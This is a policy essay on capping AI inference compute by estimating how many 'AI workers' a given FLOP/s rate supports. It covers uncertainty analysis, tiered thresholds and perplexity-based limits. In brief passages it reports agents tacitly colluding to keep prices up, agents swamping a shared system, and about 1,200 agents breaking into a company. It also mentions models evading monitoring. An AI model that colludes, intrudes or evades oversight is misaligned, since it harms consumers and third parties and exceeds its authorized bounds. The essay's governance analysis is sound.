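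A group of AI agents may also look like an organization but achieve little. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents had three hours to build a thriving civilization in the video game Minecraft. They exchanged about 5,900 messages, appointed officials, issued permits and kept a ledger of rations, but spent the run in crowded shelters, short of food.

### Copies compared with people

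A million copies of one model have less variety than a million people. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code the same name. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes agents that converged on one of two meaningless options, though they had no reward for agreeing.

Similar thinking makes extra opinions less valuable. Suppose every copy estimates the same quantity, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two copies' errors. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

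**Effective number of opinions = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

If the copies' opinions have a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are equivalent to about five independent opinions, and a million are equivalent to only ten. Shared blind spots also weaken review. If three reviewers each miss a flaw 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases when their errors are independent, but once in ten when they are copies with identical blind spots.

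An operator can reduce the correlation by giving copies different information or instructions, or by mixing models from several developers. Park and colleagues told each agent to choose an approach its teammates had not already claimed, which may help explain why their teams did so well. But agents with different information also have to share it effectively. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favored the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

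Identical behavior can also overload shared systems. When Anthropic's agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, they all began sending requests at a very high rate. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

On the other hand, similarity makes it easier for copies to coordinate with one another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents acting as competing sellers kept prices up without a private channel by matching one another's public prices to the penny. So even if a regulator blocked messages between two clusters, the copies in them might still act together.

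Copies also have large practical advantages over employees. A company that wants a thousand more specialists has to find, hire and train them, and some will leave and take their knowledge with them. An AI developer can train a model once and start as many copies as its hardware allows. It can also duplicate an agent partway through a project. If the agent has processed 100,000 tokens of background, the developer can copy its KV cache so that the new agent starts with the same context. This removes one of the main problems Brooks identified, the time experienced workers spend training newcomers.

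Copying helps less once agents start learning different things. Anthropic notes that passing on information takes an agent about as much effort as acting on it, whereas people often find long meetings worthwhile before they start work. So a group of copies may be best at jobs where every member can start with the same knowledge and then work alone.

### Where headcount overstates ability and where it understates it

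The table compares AI workers with an equal number of competent people. It applies only to work that a single agent can do at least some of the time.

| Type of work | Best evidence | Headcount as a measure of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs, such as analyzing different companies | Worker-equivalents based on finished tasks | About right |
| Large jobs with parts that a computer can check | Fermat and the finite simple groups | Too low |
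| Searching for a solution with a reliable score | Five agents matched 33 independent ones | Too low for small teams, unknown for large ones |
| Building one product with many connected parts | Groups of 10 to 80 agents making a game | Too high |
| Pooling knowledge to make a decision | Groups of four with different facts | Much too high for most models |
| Research that depends on slow experiments | METR's model-training contest | Too high |

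Some of the most worrying work is near the top of the table. Software attacks are easy to divide among agents, and an agent can usually test whether an attack works. Anthropic had 45 copies of Mythos Preview search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents with assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the assigned sections, and within those sections the two methods needed similar numbers of tokens per flaw. Working together thus didn't reduce the agents' efficiency, though it didn't clearly improve it. For this kind of task, 100,000 agents could plausibly do close to 100,000 times as much as one, until they ran out of flaws to find.

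Running a country or planning a long campaign against human opponents would depend much more on judgment and many connected decisions. A million copies might be no wiser at this than a few good advisers, though they could carry out the plans on a huge scale.

No experiment described here used more than 1,000 agents on one task, while many estimates of the cap are in the millions. The weaknesses of current teams may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will train agents for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate prompts. If they succeed, λ will rise, and the same 10^20 FLOP/s will support a more capable group even if the number of workers stays the same.

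## Choosing a cap when the worker count is uncertain

A regulator who starts from a headcount has to run the calculation in reverse. Suppose a government decides that no connected group should have more than 10,000 AI workers, roughly the combined staff of the leading AI companies. The cap is then that number multiplied by the compute each worker needs:

**Cap = largest tolerable headcount × FLOP/s per worker**

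If workers need less compute than the regulator assumed, more of them fit under the cap. A cautious regulator therefore uses a low estimate of FLOP/s per worker. To keep the chance of exceeding the headcount limit to 5 percent, it uses an estimate that the true figure has only a 5 percent chance of falling below.

### Caps for 10,000 and 1 million workers

Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workers implies a median of about 1.7×10^13 FLOP/s per worker, with a 90 percent range of about 4×10^11 to 3×10^14. For 10,000 workers, the cap would be about 1.7×10^17 FLOP/s using the median and about 4×10^15 FLOP/s using the bottom of the range.

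The next table also shows two less strict levels of confidence, both based on the assumption that the lower half of the range follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last two rows use the central estimate for the brain and Davidson's figure for a future AGI.

| Basis | FLOP/s per worker | Cap for 10,000 workers | Cap for 1 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 5% chance of too many workers | 4×10^11 | 4×10^15 | 4×10^17 |
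| Epoch AI, 10% chance | 9×10^11 | 9×10^15 | 9×10^17 |
| Epoch AI, 25% chance | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 | 4×10^18 |
| Epoch AI, 50% chance (median) | 1.7×10^13 | 1.7×10^17 | 1.7×10^19 |
| Human brain | 10^15 | 10^19 | 10^21 |
| Davidson's future AGI | 10^16 | 10^20 | 10^22 |

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s limits a group to 10,000 workers only if each one needs at least 10^16 FLOP/s. On Epoch AI's interval, the chance of that is far below 1 percent. The same cap has about a 15 percent chance of keeping a group below 1 million workers.

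The strictest cap in the table, 4×10^15 FLOP/s, is the nominal 16-bit speed of four H100s, or half of a standard server. The median cap for 10,000 workers is about 170 H100s. (The brain-based caps count minds running at the same moment. Counting eight-hour workers, as Epoch AI does, would divide them by three.)

### Why the range is so wide

FLOP/s per worker is a product of uncertain numbers, and logarithms turn a product into a sum:

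**log(FLOP/s per worker) = log(FLOP per token) + log(tokens per workday) − log(seconds in a day)**

When the inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add. If each range has the same confidence level and a roughly bell-shaped distribution on this scale, the widths combine like the sides of a right triangle:

**Combined width = √(width₁² + width₂² + …)**

Each width is in orders of magnitude. Two inputs that span a factor of ten each have a width of 1, so their combined width is 1.4, a factor of 26. Multiplying the extremes would give a factor of 100, which is too wide because both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. The widest input dominates because the widths are squared, so an input that spans two orders of magnitude adds four times as much variance as one that spans one.

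The table applies this to the ranges in Epoch AI's article, treating each as a 90 percent interval.

| Input to Epoch AI's headcount | Range | Factor | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.75 | 2% |
| Utilization | 5 to 30 percent | 6 | 17% |
| FLOP per token | 100 to 600 billion | 6 | 17% |
| Tokens per human workday | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 | 65% |

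Tokens per workday therefore contribute more uncertainty than everything else combined. This breakdown is simplified, because Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's token output from message counts. The four ranges produce a headcount interval that spans a factor of about 80, while the published interval spans a factor of 750. Much of the difference probably comes from doubt about how much human work a token represents, which Epoch AI gives as a reason for combining two methods. If all of the difference comes from that doubt, tokens per workday account for about 85 percent of the variance.

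Better information about OpenAI's data centers would hardly help in choosing a cap. A cap on operations performed doesn't depend on OpenAI's chips or utilization, but removing the uncertainty about both narrows Epoch AI's interval only from a factor of 750 to about 570. This raises the strictest cap for 10,000 workers from 3.9×10^15 to 4.5×10^15 FLOP/s.

The inputs may not be independent. A larger model uses more compute per token but may need fewer tokens to finish a job, so errors in the two inputs would partly cancel. With a correlation of −0.5, the range for FLOP/s per worker based on the article's figures would shrink from a factor of 51 to a factor of 21. A correlation of +0.5 would widen it to a factor of about 106.

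Some of the spread comes from differences between jobs rather than uncertainty. In the earlier examples, each AI worker needed about 2.5×10^13 FLOP/s for analyst work and about 2.8×10^15 for AI research. A regulator who wanted to allow at most 10,000 AI researchers could set the cap at 2.8×10^19 FLOP/s, but the same cap would allow over a million analysts. If several kinds of work are dangerous, the cap has to be based on the one that takes the least compute per worker.

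Experts also disagree about the method. A regulator might give equal weight to Epoch AI's interval and to the brain estimates, treating 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s as a 90 percent range for the brain. The median cap for 10,000 workers would then rise almost fivefold, to about 8×10^17 FLOP/s, while the cap with a 5 percent chance of allowing too many workers would only double, to about 8×10^15 FLOP/s. A cautious cap depends mostly on the lowest credible estimates, so evidence that the brain needs a lot of compute does little to raise it unless that evidence also makes the low estimates less believable.

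### The cost of each mistake

A cap that is too loose allows the group it was meant to prevent, and tightening it later may be hard. Aguirre warns that rolling back a deployed system is extremely difficult, and that even an unreleased system creates pressure to use it because it cost so much to build.

A cap that is too tight could prohibit ordinary services. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's inference fleet averaged about 1.2×10^20 FLOP/s while handling an estimated 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, along with requests from business customers. At that rate, 10^20 FLOP/s could handle about 3.5 billion messages a day, enough for 350 million users if an ordinary user sends ten.

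| Cap, if a whole service counts as one system | Messages per day | Users at 10 messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 3.5 billion | 350 million |
| 1.7×10^19 | 590 million | 59 million |
| 10^18 | 35 million | 3.5 million |
| 4×10^17 | 14 million | 1.4 million |
| 1.7×10^17 | 5.9 million | 590,000 |
| 4×10^15 | 140,000 | 14,000 |

These numbers are for the chatbots of 2025. They are probably too high for a real service, because an operator has to stay below the cap even in the busiest hour. If demand in that hour is twice the average, the cap supports half as many users. People who run coding agents all day would use far more compute than people who ask a chatbot a few questions.

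Counting each conversation as its own system would remove much of this drawback. A GPT-5 reply at 100 tokens per second needed at most 6×10^13 FLOP/s, well below even the strictest cap. But long inputs would be slow to process. Reading 128,000 tokens takes Kimi K2.6 about 2.5×10^16 FLOP, so at 4×10^15 FLOP/s a user would wait at least six seconds for the first word.

The strictest cap would also rule out useful teams of agents. In the 1,000-agent run that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, each agent used an estimated 4×10^14 FLOP/s. The regulator was willing to tolerate 10,000 workers, but a cap of 4×10^15 FLOP/s would allow only ten of these agents, because the regulator chose it in case some workers need only a thousandth as much compute.

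A simple rule from decision theory connects these costs to the chance of error a regulator should accept. Assume that the harm from either mistake grows in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude by which the cap is wrong. The best choice is then:

**Accepted chance of a loose cap = cost of tightness / (cost of tightness + cost of looseness)**

If a cap ten times too loose is as bad as one ten times too tight, the regulator should use the median. If it is 19 times as bad, the regulator should accept a 1 in 20, or 5 percent, chance that the cap is too loose.

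Someone who believes that a loose cap could lead to human extinction would want a much smaller chance than that. But at a 1 percent chance, the bell curve puts the cap for 10,000 workers at about 8×10^14 FLOP/s, less than the nominal speed of one H100. Such a result depends on the curve's shape far from its middle, where there is no evidence to check it.

### Safety factors

Chemical regulators face a similar problem when they use animal tests to set a safe dose for people. They commonly start with the highest dose that caused no observed harm and divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals. They divide by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives a combined safety factor of 100.

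For AI workers, lowering the cap from the median to the level with a 5 percent chance of error is equivalent to applying a safety factor of about 43. A factor of 100 would reduce the chance to about 2 percent. Officials can apply a fixed factor without agreeing on a probability distribution. But separate factors of 10 for model size, token use, speed and teamwork would multiply to 10,000, even though the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the unsafe direction.

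A bigger problem is that AI has no equivalent of the animal tests. Researchers have not run groups of 100, 10,000 and 1 million agents under the same conditions to see when harm begins. We can't infer a safe number from the few large groups on record either. A thousand Claude agents produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke into another company. Since the groups were nearly the same size, something other than headcount must explain why only one of them broke into a company.

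### Tiers and revision

A regulator can also set different rules for different speeds, as Aguirre does with separate thresholds for reporting and prohibition. Miotti's proposal, the other one with a strict FLOP/s limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, would regulate systems above 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibit those above 10^19 FLOP/s.

| Threshold | Duty | Median headcount | 90 percent range |
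|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Licensing or monitoring (Miotti) | 6,000 | 350 to 260,000 |
| 10^18 | Reporting (Aguirre) | 60,000 | 3,500 to 2.6 million |
| 10^19 | Prohibition (Miotti) | 600,000 | 35,000 to 26 million |
| 10^20 | Prohibition (Aguirre) | 6 million | 350,000 to 260 million |

Tiers suit an uncertain worker count because a company that reports a harmless system only does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a prohibition would deny it the system. The regulator can therefore set the reporting threshold at the cautious end of the range and the prohibition threshold near the median. For 1 million workers, these are 4×10^17 and 1.7×10^19 FLOP/s, fairly close to Miotti's two thresholds. For 10,000 workers, they are 4×10^15 and 1.7×10^17 FLOP/s, and both of Aguirre's thresholds are too high.

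Reports could also make a higher cap safe. Suppose companies had to disclose how many tokens their agents use to finish standard jobs, and this narrowed the range for tokens per workday to a factor of ten. If the median stayed the same and FLOP per token were still uncertain by a factor of six, the cap for 10,000 workers at a 5 percent chance of error would rise from 4×10^15 to about 4×10^16. Companies would have a reason to cooperate, because the industry would get ten times as much compute at the same risk.

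Any cap would need regular revision. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If compute per worker fell as quickly, the cap would have to fall sixfold a year just to keep the number of workers constant. Aguirre's list of provisions allows adjustments but gives no timetable or test for them. The forum post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that slowdown rules should be conditional, so that regulators can adjust them as evidence arrives.

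The cap could fall automatically each year unless the regulator finds that the compute per finished task has stayed the same. Automatic cuts are harder to lobby against than new decisions, but they would leave companies with chips they could no longer use together. The change in compute per task is also hard to measure. A formula tied to a test like METR's could move the cap when only the test has changed. For example, a revised task set raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55 percent.

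### Counting tokens or agents instead

A law could limit tokens per second instead of FLOP/s. At 2.7 million tokens per workday, the median that Epoch AI's figures imply, 10,000 workers produce about 310,000 tokens per second. Aguirre suggests that hardware controls could license inference by time, FLOP or "possibly tokens", and the operator would need new permission after each allotment.

A cap on tokens would remove uncertainty about FLOP per token, but that is the smaller part of the problem. It would also encourage companies to use larger models to get more work out of each token. Tokens aren't a standard unit, either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. The same report would therefore use up more of Anthropic's allowance.

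Counting agents is even more direct, because a limit of 10,000 agents running at once needs no conversion from compute. But an agent that works 100 times as fast as a person would count the same as a slow one. Operators would have good reason to replace many slow agents with a few fast ones, so the law would also need to limit each agent's speed. Aguirre describes chips that could enforce a speed limit, and chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which would restrict cluster size.

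Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research AI does, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. These measurements are meant to inform the public, but a regulator could base limits on them instead of a worker count. If the concern is that AI will speed up its own development, the share of research that AI does measures that risk more directly than the number of workers, but it is much harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

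*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes giving each company a yearly allowance of inference FLOP that it could use or sell. A company with a popular chatbot could then grow by buying allowances from companies that need less. But the scheme would be a poor way to limit dangerous groups of AI workers, since one company could buy up allowances and run a very large group for a short time. A rate cap would limit the size of a group but not its total work, so 10,000 workers could run for ten years and do as much as 100,000 workers do in one.

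### Limits on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI can become relative to people. It followed *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

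Such a limit requires no estimate of compute per worker, but it doesn't restrict the number of workers, so a company could run 100 million copies of any model that met the standard. A FLOP/s cap limits the number of copies but lets each one become smarter, so the two rules could complement each other.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not specify a number for the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

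Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, so it misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems. Kaplan's example, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), is that GPT-4.5 had a better prediction score than o3 but a lower score for overall ability, 137 against 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

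Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make the prediction score look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

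The first objection has good support. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly all the progress made between those two models.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the effect across 19 open reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If closed models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they do, particularly if a limit made developers put all their effort into the later stages of training.

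*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easy it could be to cheat a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any word containing one, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about whether a change in training counts as cheating. FLOP/s is harder to fake in this way, because a chip's top speed doesn't depend on what its owner runs.

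*How to pace the US frontier*, also by the AI Futures Project, which published that analysis, suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to spend all their compute on inference, leaving none for building better models. This rule would conflict with an inference cap that treated a company's whole service as one system, because the company could obey both only by switching off most of its chips. The rules are compatible if the cap counts unrelated customers separately.

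### A rough cap now or no number at all

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked US one places any obligation on inference. It cites four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold. One is to run a smaller model with much more computation per answer, which a rate cap could restrict.

Supporters of a rough cap can also argue that cutting it to a tenth cuts the largest permitted group of workers to a tenth, however much compute each worker needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* defends compute thresholds as an indirect but objective measure that lets regulators act early, whereas tests of a finished model can't cover every risk. Larsen and colleagues make a similar case for a perplexity limit. They acknowledge that developers might game it, but would still adopt it because a baseline standard could be amended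 over time.

That argument holds only if amendments follow. Aguirre raised his example cap ten-thousandfold between 2024 and 2025 without giving a reason. A cap that is far too loose might also do harm by leading governments to think they had dealt with the problem.

One objection to setting any cap is that the evidence can justify almost any number. For a limit of 10,000 workers, the caps in the table range from 4×10^15 to 10^20 FLOP/s, a factor of 25,000. A company that wants a loose cap can cite the brain-based estimate, and a campaigner who wants a strict one can cite the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The limit of 10,000 is equally disputable, because nobody knows how many AI workers are dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes a similar complaint about perplexity from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

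This objection is much stronger against a precise cap than against a rough one. The evidence is too imprecise to choose between caps of 10^17 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s, but it strongly suggests that 10^20 FLOP/s is too high to keep a group below 10,000 workers.

A regulator could also avoid converting compute to workers by capping connected groups at about the largest size that developers already run. The 1,000-agent Fermat team used an estimated 4×10^17 FLOP/s, though companies may have run larger groups without disclosing them. A cap at that level would not depend on a theory of human thought, and developers who wanted a larger group would have to show why it was safe. It happens to match the cap that Epoch AI's interval gives for a 95 percent chance of staying below 1 million workers.
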